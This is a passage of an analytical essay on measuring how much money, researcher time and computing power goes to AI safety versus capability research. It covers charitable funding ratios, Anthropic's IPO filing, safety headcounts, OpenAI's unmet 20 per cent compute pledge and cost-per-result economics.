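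The company had grown enormously in between, so computing explains only part of the difference. The weekly figure is also rough. It applies a percentage from one week to average spending over an earlier half-year, the $5.93 billion may cover more than Anthropic counts as research, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety work. At that weekly rate, Anthropic's safety computing would cost about $700 million a year. Even if the true amount were half that, it alone would be more than ten times the older estimate for all four companies.

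A company's accounts would be a better source if they listed security as a separate cost. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October so it could sell shares to the public. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose (in this case, the responsible development of advanced AI). Investors might reasonably want to know how much that purpose costs them.

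Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides Anthropic's costs into serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research is presumably within R&D, alongside the training of the company's next models, so the published categories don't show how much Anthropic spends on it. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how it decides what share of its computing power each kind of work gets.

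Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic wants investors to see a normal company and so plays down how much it would pay for safety. A company courting regulators or recruiting safety researchers has the opposite incentive. Either way, outsiders should be careful with a figure that a company chooses to publish once, for one audience. An annual line in audited accounts would be harder to tailor in this way.

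### What companies spend on capability research

Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the only notable companies for which it found enough data. The Chinese figures come from documents the two companies published when they sold shares in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports of the company's own projections.

| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
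|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (including other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| **Total** | **9,700** | **314** | **312** |
| **R&D compute as a share of the total** | **42%** | **45%** | **59%** |

None of the three columns has a row for safety. R&D compute is the closest figure to spending on capability research, but it includes any computing that the safety teams used and leaves out researchers' pay. Adding all of Anthropic's staff and other costs would raise its research total from $4.1 billion to $7.0 billion, though some of those costs were certainly not for research.

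Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which drew on a draft of the prospectus, later put Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 at $12.65 billion, 30 per cent above Epoch AI's figure. Most of the difference lies outside computing. Epoch AI's two computing rows add up to $6.8 billion, and the draft listed $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI had called its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative, but the computing part was fairly close.

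Spending then rose quickly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing bill was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware subtracted $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free use of Claude, the company's chatbot, which left $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. The same calculation for a year earlier gave $1.20 billion. The remainder includes staff using Claude for ordinary office work, so it overstates research spending by an unknown amount.

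Other, larger figures for Anthropic measure something else. Reuters reported that the company planned to spend $518 billion on cloud, computing and infrastructure in the coming years. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a higher figure a month later. Tom's Hardware added up the deals that Anthropic named in its filing and got between $782 billion and $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that such totals differ because some come from an earlier draft and some combine minimum payments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic blacked out its own total in the public version of the filing.

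These sums are commitments for a decade or more, and much of the computing will serve customers. Anthropic can also leave some of the deals early. Its agreement with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion, but after the first few months of 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Comparing $807 billion with a year's grants for security research would repeat the mistake of counting a pledge as spending, this time on the capability side.

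### Why published ratios differ so much

People usually summarise these figures as a ratio of capability spending to security spending. The table below compares five possible figures for capability spending with two estimates of a year's charitable funding for AI safety. The estimates are $566 million, from Manifund's rows for 2025, and $200 million, from the Paris Peace Forum. Each cell gives the capability spending for every dollar of charitable funding.

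| Other side of the comparison | Amount ($ billion) | Per dollar of $566 million | Per dollar of $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 4.1 | $7 | $21 |
| Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 (Reuters) | 12.65 | $22 | $63 |
| R&D compute of five companies the size of Anthropic (assumption) | 20.5 | $36 | $103 |
| Anthropic's future computing deals, average year (Tom's Hardware) | 103 | $182 | $515 |
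| World investment in AI (assumed figure) | 300 | $530 | $1,500 |

The answers range from $7 to $1,500, a factor of about two hundred. The choice of estimate for charitable funding accounts for less than a factor of three. The rest comes from what people count as capability spending, which may cover one company or the whole world, and research alone or everything an AI business buys.

The third row is a guess at the leading developers' combined spending on R&D computing. Epoch AI could not find comparable figures for OpenAI or Google, and if they spend more than Anthropic, the true total is higher than the guess. The last two rows include data centres that will be used mostly to serve customers if demand is high enough. These rows can also include the same dollar twice. When Amazon builds a data centre and Anthropic rents it, the construction appears as Amazon's investment and the rent as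 Anthropic's expense. This is the same error as counting both a grant and its regrant, but it could matter far more because the sums are so large.

All ten ratios compare charities' spending with companies' spending, so they leave out the security research that companies pay for themselves. Anthropic's safety computing might cost about $700 million a year at the 2026 rate, more than every charity on Manifund's list gave in 2025. Within that company, a split of 6 per cent for safety and 94 per cent for everything else would mean about $16 for everything else per dollar for safety. Working out how society divides its money would require adding up spending by charities, spending by governments and all the companies' internal spending, which is mostly missing.

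A ratio can also change little while both amounts grow rapidly. If charities do give $1.85 billion in 2026, that will be more than three times their 2025 total. Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use was about $11.9 billion a year in the first half of 2026, nearly three times Epoch AI's figure for 2025. Anthropic would then be spending $6.40 on this computing for every dollar charities give, compared with $7.20 the year before. If the planned grants came to only $1 billion, the figure would rise to about $12.

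The best-known kind of figure is a single ratio. The Paris Peace Forum says that for every $400 the world invests each year in advancing AI capabilities, charities put about $1 into AI safety and security research. A footnote bases this on "hundreds of billions of dollars" of capability investment and about $200 million of charitable funding. Those amounts don't match the ratio, because 400 times $200 million is only $80 billion. If capability investment were $200 billion, the ratio would be 1 to 1,000, and at $300 billion it would be 1 to 1,500.

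The published ratio fits newer data better. Four hundred times Manifund's $566 million is $226 billion, which is consistent with "hundreds of billions". The forum's figure for charity was probably too low, and its ratio was too small for the figures it used, so the two errors roughly cancel. The ratio still compares charitable grants with commercial investment, so it is not the share of all AI spending that goes to security.

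The forum does not think the total is the main problem. Its white paper examines research on how attackers might use AI to break into computer systems, which falls between AI safety and ordinary cybersecurity. The forum found that AI safety charities seldom fund this work and that public cybersecurity programmes rarely extend to it. Researchers told the forum that reviewers judged their proposals too applied for research money and too immature for any other kind.

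Even when funding comes through, it can be late. One American funder told the forum that five months was probably the best case between a call for proposals and the first payment. The British institute estimated in early 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could finish alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the models could finish tasks twice as long by the time a research team received its first payment.

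The forum is setting up a programme to coordinate these funders, so it has an interest in concluding that they lack coordination. Its map of funders is also a poor measure of how little money reaches the subject. The map lists Open Philanthropy's cumulative grants beside a ten-year programme that ended in 2023 and a new five-year pledge of $100 million from the Hewlett Foundation. The forum warns that these amounts are not directly comparable. Protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks is a priority of the Hewlett pledge. Spread evenly, the pledge would add $20 million a year, but the foundation has not committed all of it to research.

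## Counting researcher time and computing power

Funding totals are hard to compare because prices change and published figures mix money paid with money promised. An analyst can instead count people, working hours or computing power. These counts need no correction for inflation, but someone still has to decide which work is security research. AI companies also publish little about how they use their staff and chips.

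### People at safety organisations

A headcount from September 2025 lists 70 technical AI safety research organisations, of which 68 were still active, with 620 full-time equivalents (FTE). A second list has 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy, with 489 FTE, bringing the field's total to about 1,100. The same analyst estimated 400 FTE for 2022, of which 300 were technical.

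To find the organisations, the analyst used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. The analyst then looked at each organisation's website, LinkedIn pages and publications and made an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on safety.

Readers soon found mistakes. Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in another. Another version of the count, with one fewer active organisation, totals 604. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the list credited with 10 FTE, put the real figure at about 18. The researcher's main objection was that the list covers only organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. It includes some university groups but omits academics who work on alignment in ordinary computer science departments. It also omits many Chinese groups, even some with "AI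 safety" in their names.

The lists also overcount in places. The policy list gives 25 FTE to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its research concerned the risks of very advanced AI. The technical list includes 20 FTE for SERI MATS, whose staff run a training programme. The analyst agreed that the total measures people at safety organisations and is only a proxy for the size of the field.

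One reader noticed that the analyst kept revising the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true current total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than estimated, or 930 to 1,240 FTE for the technical field. But part of the revision came from a change in how the analyst estimated past staff, so the undercount may be smaller.

That change also affects the growth rate. A curve fitted to the data shows technical FTE growing by 21 per cent a year, but the calculation assigns every organisation its 2025 staff from the year of its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is given 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. Overcounting staff in the early years makes growth look slower than it was. The analyst's separate estimates of 300 for 2022 and about 600 for 2025 imply growth of 26 per cent a year, although some of that increase comes from finding organisations that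 the first search missed.

Another reader thought capability research was growing faster, at 30 to 40 per cent a year, partly because OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. But many of the new employees may not do research, since most companies that grow tenfold hire a lot of people for other work.

### Safety staff inside AI companies

The September 2025 list has 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and none at xAI, or 85 in all. Six months later, Olson (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a column reprinted by Mint, that 373 people at the same four companies worked full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy. Replacing the 85 with 373 would raise the list's technical total from 620 to 908.

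The companies had declined to provide numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai defined safety work broadly, counting people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, fellows on temporary contracts, and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. It also looked for safety staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". Many of these people would not belong in a count of researchers, which probably explains part of the gap between 85 and 373.

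OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figures. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 for Anthropic "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. This could well be true. If 1,000 engineers each spent 5 per cent of their time on safety, they would add 50 FTE and bring Anthropic's total to 169. Outsiders cannot check this because only Anthropic knows how its engineers spend their time.

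The 373 people are about 3.4 per cent of the more than 11,000 who work at the four companies. That percentage is a poor measure of how the companies divide their research, because many of the 11,000 work in sales, support or administration. A better measure would divide the 373 by the number of researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12 per cent of Anthropic's open roles and 7 per cent of OpenAI's in early March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 per cent. Job postings show whom a company wants to hire next, not whom it employs, and one posting may lead to ten hires or none. Still, if a third of the 11,000 were researchers, the 373 would be about 10 per cent of them, and if only 12 per cent were, the 373 would be about 28 per cent.

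### Publications as a proxy for time

Companies do not publish timesheets, so some people look at what their researchers publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. For each item, a language model estimated from its title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis then counted each item as safety or not safety and used a statistical model to fit a trend for each company.

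The share of safety work rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. The blog's author suggests Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams publish more. The companies also publish differently. A post on the front page of a company's website is more significant than a paper in an index, and OpenAI seems to be choosier than Anthropic about what it posts. The author thinks Google DeepMind's share is the closest of the three to how its researchers divide their time.

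The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so classifying one post differently could move the share for a typical year by 17 percentage points. Google DeepMind's index covers three years and has nearly 80 papers for each year, so its trend is more reliable. Titles are also weaker evidence than the abstracts that Delaney and colleagues read for their count.

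The author thinks the biggest fault is that every item counts the same. Suppose a company publishes 20 safety papers that each took one person six months, and 20 capability papers that each took one person eighteen months. Half of its papers are about safety, but only a quarter of its research time went to them (120 months out of 480). If the company also keeps some capability research secret, safety's true share is lower still. Unpublished safety research can have the opposite effect, and safety researchers at Google DeepMind have told the author that they find it harder than colleagues elsewhere to get permission to publish.

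Conference papers, such as those Silva classified, are less affected by any one company's decisions about what to publicize. But many come from universities, so they provide little evidence of how the leading companies use their staff.

### What companies could measure themselves

Companies could replace most of this guesswork with their own records. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, mainly to track how far AI is taking over AI research. Four of them count research inputs. They rate each measure's feasibility and its sensitivity, which is how much it might expose about the company's plans or staff.

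| Measure | What the company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allocation | Average share of researchers' time spent on each activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority, and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Distribution of computing | Operations used for each kind of training, for experiments, evaluation, internal AI use and customers | Moderate to high | High |
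| Capital share | Computing as a percentage of R&D spending | High | Moderate |

To measure time, the company would install software that uses AI to recognise what a researcher is doing on screen, such as debugging code or reviewing an AI system's output. Employees may object to the intrusion. The software would also miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on the walk home, and would not measure how much effort each hour took. The suggested categories make it hard to compare security with capability research because they describe activities rather than purposes. Debugging looks the same whether the code trains a stronger model or tests a safeguard, so the company would have to link each hour to a project and then classify the project.

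A headcount is easier because personnel departments already have the records. Chan and colleagues would leave out sales and legal staff and people who build products on top of existing models, which would solve the problem with the 11,000. They warn that headcounts also change for reasons unrelated to research, such as a tight labour market. A falling headcount may mean AI has replaced researchers. But headcounts could also rise as AI improves, because people who can do what AI cannot yet do become more valuable.

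Companies probably also track their computing use closely, since large training runs need months of planning and reserved hardware. Sorting that use into categories is harder, and each company might define the categories differently. Computing use is also what companies most want to hide from competitors. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing they used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training a model.

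The formula for the capital share is

capital share = (computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending) × 100

where total R&D spending includes staff, computing and everything else. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI's figures give 4.1 / 7.0, or about 59 per cent, as a minimum, since some of the $7.0 billion was not for research. The share may rise because AI systems are doing more of the work, but also because chips have become dearer, the company is training a bigger model, or somebody is wasting computing power.

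The capital share indicates how much a headcount leaves out. When computing accounts for most of a company's research costs, counting its researchers misses most of its investment in research. The share could differ between security and capability teams, so it is worth calculating separately for each.

Companies would supply the data for all four measures, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders might be unable to verify it. A company afraid of regulation could understate how much of its research is done by AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations collect some of the data, and that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps so that governments can publish totals for the whole industry.

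### Shares of computing power

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish such figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company allocates computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations check the numbers from inside the company.

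Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July, but about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research. Safety's share of the rest must have been below 6 per cent. If AI-driven research used a quarter of all R&D compute that week, for example, safety had 4 per cent of the remainder. One likely reason is that the remainder includes training new models, which takes an enormous amount of compute and usually counts as capability work.

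Anthropic cautions that computing is an imperfect measure of a company's attention to safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing as training a leading model. Suppose a company has 100 security researchers who each use $200,000 of computing a year and 100 capability researchers who each use $2 million. Security has half of the people but only 9 per cent of the computing, so the company could accurately quote the first figure and a critic the second.

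A low share of computing power is harmless if security researchers have all they can use. It is a bad sign if they keep asking for more and managers refuse, as apparently happened at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI announced its four-year pledge of computing power for alignment in July 2023. It set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, as its main effort and expected many other teams to contribute.

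*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra between reviews, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published one notable paper, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said a lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

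In May 2024, less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The evidence that the team was short of compute is strong. Although the sources were anonymous, they agreed about the shortage, and Leike supported their account under his own name.

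It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written, because the company never settled how to calculate the 20 per cent. One source said the team did not know whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent in each of the first three and most of the total in the fourth.

The pledge was also a share of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the company's total would shrink if OpenAI kept buying more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the recent growth in OpenAI's spending on computing at threefold a year. In the table, OpenAI's computing power is assumed to have grown at that rate throughout, starting from 100 units.

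| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing (units) | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| Alignment's share at 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Alignment's share at 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise by giving alignment 2 per cent of the computing it used over the four years. Most people who read "20%" in 2023 probably expected a much larger share.

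Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by the New Yorker, reports that the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. That is well below 5 per cent in the first year, but it fits the reading in which most of the computing comes in the fourth year, by which time the team no longer existed. Other teams may also have used computing for alignment, and the four years run until July 2027, but only OpenAI has the figures to settle the matter.

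Older chips generally do fewer operations an hour, so a team with 2 per cent of a company's chips may have less than 2 per cent of its computing power if those chips are older than the rest. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations instead of chips.

The choice of total also matters when measuring OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Epoch AI later pointed out that only a tenth of the R&D compute spending, or about $500 million, went on final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, basic research and other R&D. Epoch AI has no separate figure for safety.

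If OpenAI had used $100 million of computing for safety that year, it could have described this as equal to 20 per cent of its spending on final training runs, as 2 per cent of its R&D compute, or as 1.5 per cent of all its computing. The 2 per cent figure is the most useful for comparing kinds of research, because the 20 per cent figure leaves out most capability research and the 1.5 per cent figure includes computing used to serve customers.

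The $5 billion is uncertain. Epoch AI worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors before the end of 2024. The documents listed $1 billion for research computing, with the cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the 2024 amount $2 billion, and added $3 billion for training. Assuming three years would raise the R&D total to $6 billion. Estimates for individual training runs are also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI allowed for a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Those ranges imply a total between about 86 million and 396 million chip-hours.

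### Why an hour is not a constant unit

An FTE measures working time, and two people can achieve very different amounts in the same time. According to Mint, a core team of about a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of the protein-folding work that won Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis a share of a Nobel prize in 2024. A small security team could be as exceptional, but its size would not show whether it was.

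One way to allow for skill is to weight each hour by pay, so that an hour from someone who earns $1 million counts as much as five hours from someone who earns $200,000. Chan and colleagues suggest salaries as one indicator of performance, along with computing budgets and the amount of code people write. They also note that a breakthrough may follow a long period without visible results. Pay also reflects demand, so if companies bid up the salaries of capability researchers, the weighted hours rise even if nobody is working harder or better.

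How much a researcher can do in an hour also depends on computing power. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Much of that computing serves customers, but unless the number of researchers grew about as fast as the computing left for them, each now has far more to work with. Security researchers benefit only if the company lets them use it. A member of OpenAI's Superalignment team and a colleague training the next model each counted as one full-time equivalent (FTE), although the colleague could run far larger experiments.

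AI tools also change how much a researcher can get done in an hour. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own). Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it surveyed 130 of its employees, and their median estimate was that one new model had increased output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

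METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems and studies their effects on research, uses a standard formula from economics to show why more code does not mean equally more research. In its simplest version,

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

where Y is research output, C the amount of code, N the amount of everything else that research needs (such as ideas and analysis), and β the share of time that researchers spend on coding. If coding takes half their time and they produce eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. If coding takes a third of their time, output only doubles. Coding would have to take two-thirds of their time for output to rise fourfold, as the median employee believed. A variant that METR also considers allows for cases where extra code is a poor substitute for ideas, and the gain is then smaller.

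So an hour of research in 2026 may produce as much as two or three hours did in 2023, though the gain depends on the kind of work. A security team that mainly writes software to monitor AI agents might gain much more from coding tools than a team that mainly reads transcripts and thinks about what a model is trying to do. An FTE total would not show this difference.

A headcount leaves out AI agents that do research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a project in which nine agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. A full-time worker would need more than five months to put in that many hours, but $18,000 barely changes a spending total.

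The scale inside Anthropic is much larger. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. If each ran around the clock, they would work 263 million hours a year. Dividing by a standard year of 1,800 hours gives 146,000 FTE, over two hundred times the size of the technical safety field in the 2025 headcount. If the OECD's rule that nobody counts for more than one FTE were applied to agents, the total would be 30,000. Neither number means much, because an hour of an agent's work may be worth more than a person's on one task and nothing on another.

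If Anthropic divided these agents among types of work in the same proportions as its computing for AI-driven research in July, 12 per cent of them, or 3,600, would work on safety. Glass.ai counted 119 people working on safety there in March. Judged by headcount, a company could look as though it had abandoned security when it had replaced half of its security researchers with agents. It could also keep all of those researchers and assign thousands of agents to capability research without changing its headcount.

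Computing power does include the agents, because they run on chips, but it leaves out human time. An analyst therefore needs both figures, which can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company cuts its security team from 100 researchers to 80 while doubling the team's computing from 10 million chip-hours to 20 million. To decide whether the company's security effort has grown, the analyst has to express researchers and chip-hours in the same unit, and the obvious one is cost. Epoch AI estimated that an hour on a leading chip of the time cost between $1.50 and $3. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, the team's total input falls from $115 million to $110 million at the lower chip price, but rises from $130 million to $140 million at the higher one. The answer again depends on prices, even though the purpose of counting people and chips was to avoid relying on them.

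## How cost per result changes the comparison

Total spending, even when it includes the dollar value of researchers and computing, measures only what went into the research. Cost per result is a field's spending, including spending on failed projects, divided by the number of comparable results it produced. A field with a larger budget than another can produce fewer results if its cost per result is high enough.

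### The argument

Let S and C be the amounts spent on security research and capability research over some period, and let s and c be the corresponding costs per result.

1. By the definition of cost per result, security research produces S/s results and capability research produces C/c.
2. Security research therefore produces fewer results whenever S/s < C/c, which is the same as S/C < s/c.
3. The two costs can differ, because the two kinds of research use different mixes of people and computing, and because some problems are harder than others.
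4. So nobody can tell from S and C alone which kind of research produced more results.

The first two steps are algebra. The third is hard to deny because it is only the claim that the costs can differ. Only evidence can settle whether security results cost more than capability results, but the argument also applies if they cost less.

Suppose security research receives $150 million and each result costs $3 million, while capability research receives $100 million and each result costs $1 million. Security produces 50 results and capability produces 100, even though security receives 50% more money. Security would need $300 million, three times capability's funding, to produce as many results. A minister could truthfully announce that the country spends more on security than on capability, but that could mislead people about which field produces more results.

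When security results cost less than capability results, spending totals understate security's share of the results. If security receives $50 million and capability $400 million, capability gets eight times as much money. But if a security result costs $250,000 and a capability result costs $4 million, security produces 200 results and capability 100. Someone who knew only the budgets would conclude that security was badly neglected. Safety research at Anthropic has about 6 per cent of the research computing, so it would produce more results than all the other research there only if each result needed less than about a sixteenth as much computing.

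The spending also has to be the spending that produced the results. Suppose results arrive two years after the money is spent, and the security budget doubles in that time from $50 million to $100 million. Dividing this year's budget by this year's results makes each result look twice as expensive as it was, because the earlier $50 million paid for those results. This error is most likely in fast-growing fields.

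### Growth rates

The same reasoning applies to change over time:

growth in results ≈ growth in spending − growth in cost per result

In the table, security and capability research each start with a budget of $100 million a year and 100 results. Security's budget grows faster, but each security result becomes more expensive while each capability result becomes cheaper.

| | Security | Capability |
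|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly growth in cost per result | 20% | −10% |
| Yearly growth in results, by subtraction | 10% | 30% |
| Yearly growth in results, exact | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Annual spending after five years | $371 million | $249 million |
| Cost per result after five years | $2.49 million | $0.59 million |
| Annual results after five years | 149 | 421 |

Security ends with about 1.5 times as much money as capability but only about a third as many results. Security's results grow more slowly than capability's whenever its lead in spending growth (10 percentage points here) is smaller than the gap between the growth rates of the two fields' costs per result (30 points).

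Subtracting growth in cost per result from growth in spending is accurate only when both rates are small, and AI budgets often grow much faster. If spending triples in a year and cost per result doubles, subtraction gives 200 − 100 = 100 per cent growth in results. The true figure is 50 per cent, because 3 divided by 2 is 1.5. Economists usually do this division by subtracting logarithms.

### Dearer inputs and fewer results per input

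A result can become more expensive in two ways:

cost per result = price of an input × inputs needed per result

Suppose a typical security result takes four researcher-years at $250,000 each, or $1 million. If pay rises to $375,000, the result costs $1.5 million. If pay stays the same but the remaining problems are harder and take six researcher-years, a result also costs $1.5 million. A company's accounts would look the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Training more researchers may bring pay down, whereas harder problems may need a new approach. If both changes happen, the cost rises to $2.25 million.

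Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate the two for AI. They want to know whether AI systems could speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. To find out, they need to know how fast research effort is growing, and they show that

growth in research effort = growth in spending − growth in input prices

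Research effort here means the quantity of researchers and computing, with each input weighted by its share of spending. If effort grows faster than results, each result is taking more work, regardless of how prices have changed.

### Research price indices

To use this formula, the analyst needs a research price index, such as the biomedical one that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis updates every year for the NIH.

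Between 2003 and 2026, the NIH's cash budget rose 75 per cent, to $47.493 billion, but its purchasing power fell 10.3 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. The price of biomedical research must therefore have risen by about 95 per cent. On average, the budget grew 2.5 per cent a year and prices rose 2.9 per cent, so the NIH could buy about half a per cent less research each year. The cash budget fell in only three of the years up to 2015, but purchasing power declined fairly steadily over that period.

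The biomedical index measures the cost of inputs but not the results they produce. If a drug trial needs twice as many patients as it used to, the trial costs more but the index does not change.

AI research has no such index, and Cunningham and colleagues found that no existing one suits it, because the price of computing falls rapidly and wages do not. They suggest that AI companies publish their total R&D spending and their own price index. A company would have some freedom to choose the basket of inputs that made its efforts look best, so it should publish the basket too.

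A single price index for the whole industry could also mislead. Suppose pay rises by 10 per cent in a year while the price of computing falls by 30 per cent. For a security team that spends 80 per cent of its budget on people and the rest on computing, prices rise by 2 per cent overall. For a capability team that spends 30 per cent on people and the rest on computing, they fall by 18 per cent. If both budgets grow by 20 per cent, the security team can buy about 18 per cent more inputs and the capability team about 46 per cent more. Comparing the two teams therefore requires a separate index for each, and companies don't publish the spending shares needed to build them.

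### When funding raises pay

Extra funding can make research more expensive. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when the US government spent more on research, a significant part of the money went into higher wages. This happened because most R&D spending pays salaries, and the supply of scientists and engineers responds only weakly to pay. The effect was strongest in occupations related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

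Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that the study covered 1968 to 1994, and that civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. This supports Goolsbee's explanation, because a general engineering boom would probably have raised their pay too. The magazine also reported that most of the money went into salaries, a stronger claim than the "significant fraction" in Goolsbee's summary.

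Goolsbee estimates that the usual measures of how well R&D policy works may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, a programme that officials credit with 100 extra projects produced only 67 to 77, and each cost 30 to 50 per cent more than the officials thought.

Higher pay also affects employers who received none of the money. Goolsbee gives the example of a computer manufacturer that has no federal funding but must still pay the going rate for electrical engineers, so it can afford less research. AI security and capability teams compete for some of the same people, so growth in capability budgets could raise the cost of a security result. A large security grant to one organisation could also raise costs for a small one that got nothing. If security funding rose by 50 per cent and pay by 20 per cent, the field could employ only 25 per cent more people.

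In a later study, *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that when government-financed R&D in an industry or firm rose by 10 per cent, privately funded R&D there rose by 5 to 6 per cent. The additional private research also raised productivity, so the extra spending can't all have gone into higher pay. This conflicts with Goolsbee's claim that government funding crowds out private research, but not with the finding that it raises wages. Firms may pay more for each engineer and still hire more of them, perhaps because public research has given them something new to develop. The effect on pay should weaken with time, as higher salaries draw more people into the field.

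### Fewer results from each researcher

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) adjust R&D spending for pay to measure how much each researcher achieves. They divide the spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of "effective researchers" it could hire. At an average of $100,000 a year, for example, $10 billion would hire 100,000. They then divide a field's yearly rate of improvement by this number and call the result research productivity.

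The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew steadily by about 35 per cent a year. The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold over the same period, so each one contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate by the end. The dollar cost of each doubling rose even more because researchers' pay also increased.

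| Field and measure of improvement | Period | Research effort | Results per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, productivity growth | 1930s–2000s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |
| Computer chips, transistor density | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn, yield per acre (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
| Corn, yield per acre (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Up 5-fold | Down 12-fold |
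| Cotton, yield per acre (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold |
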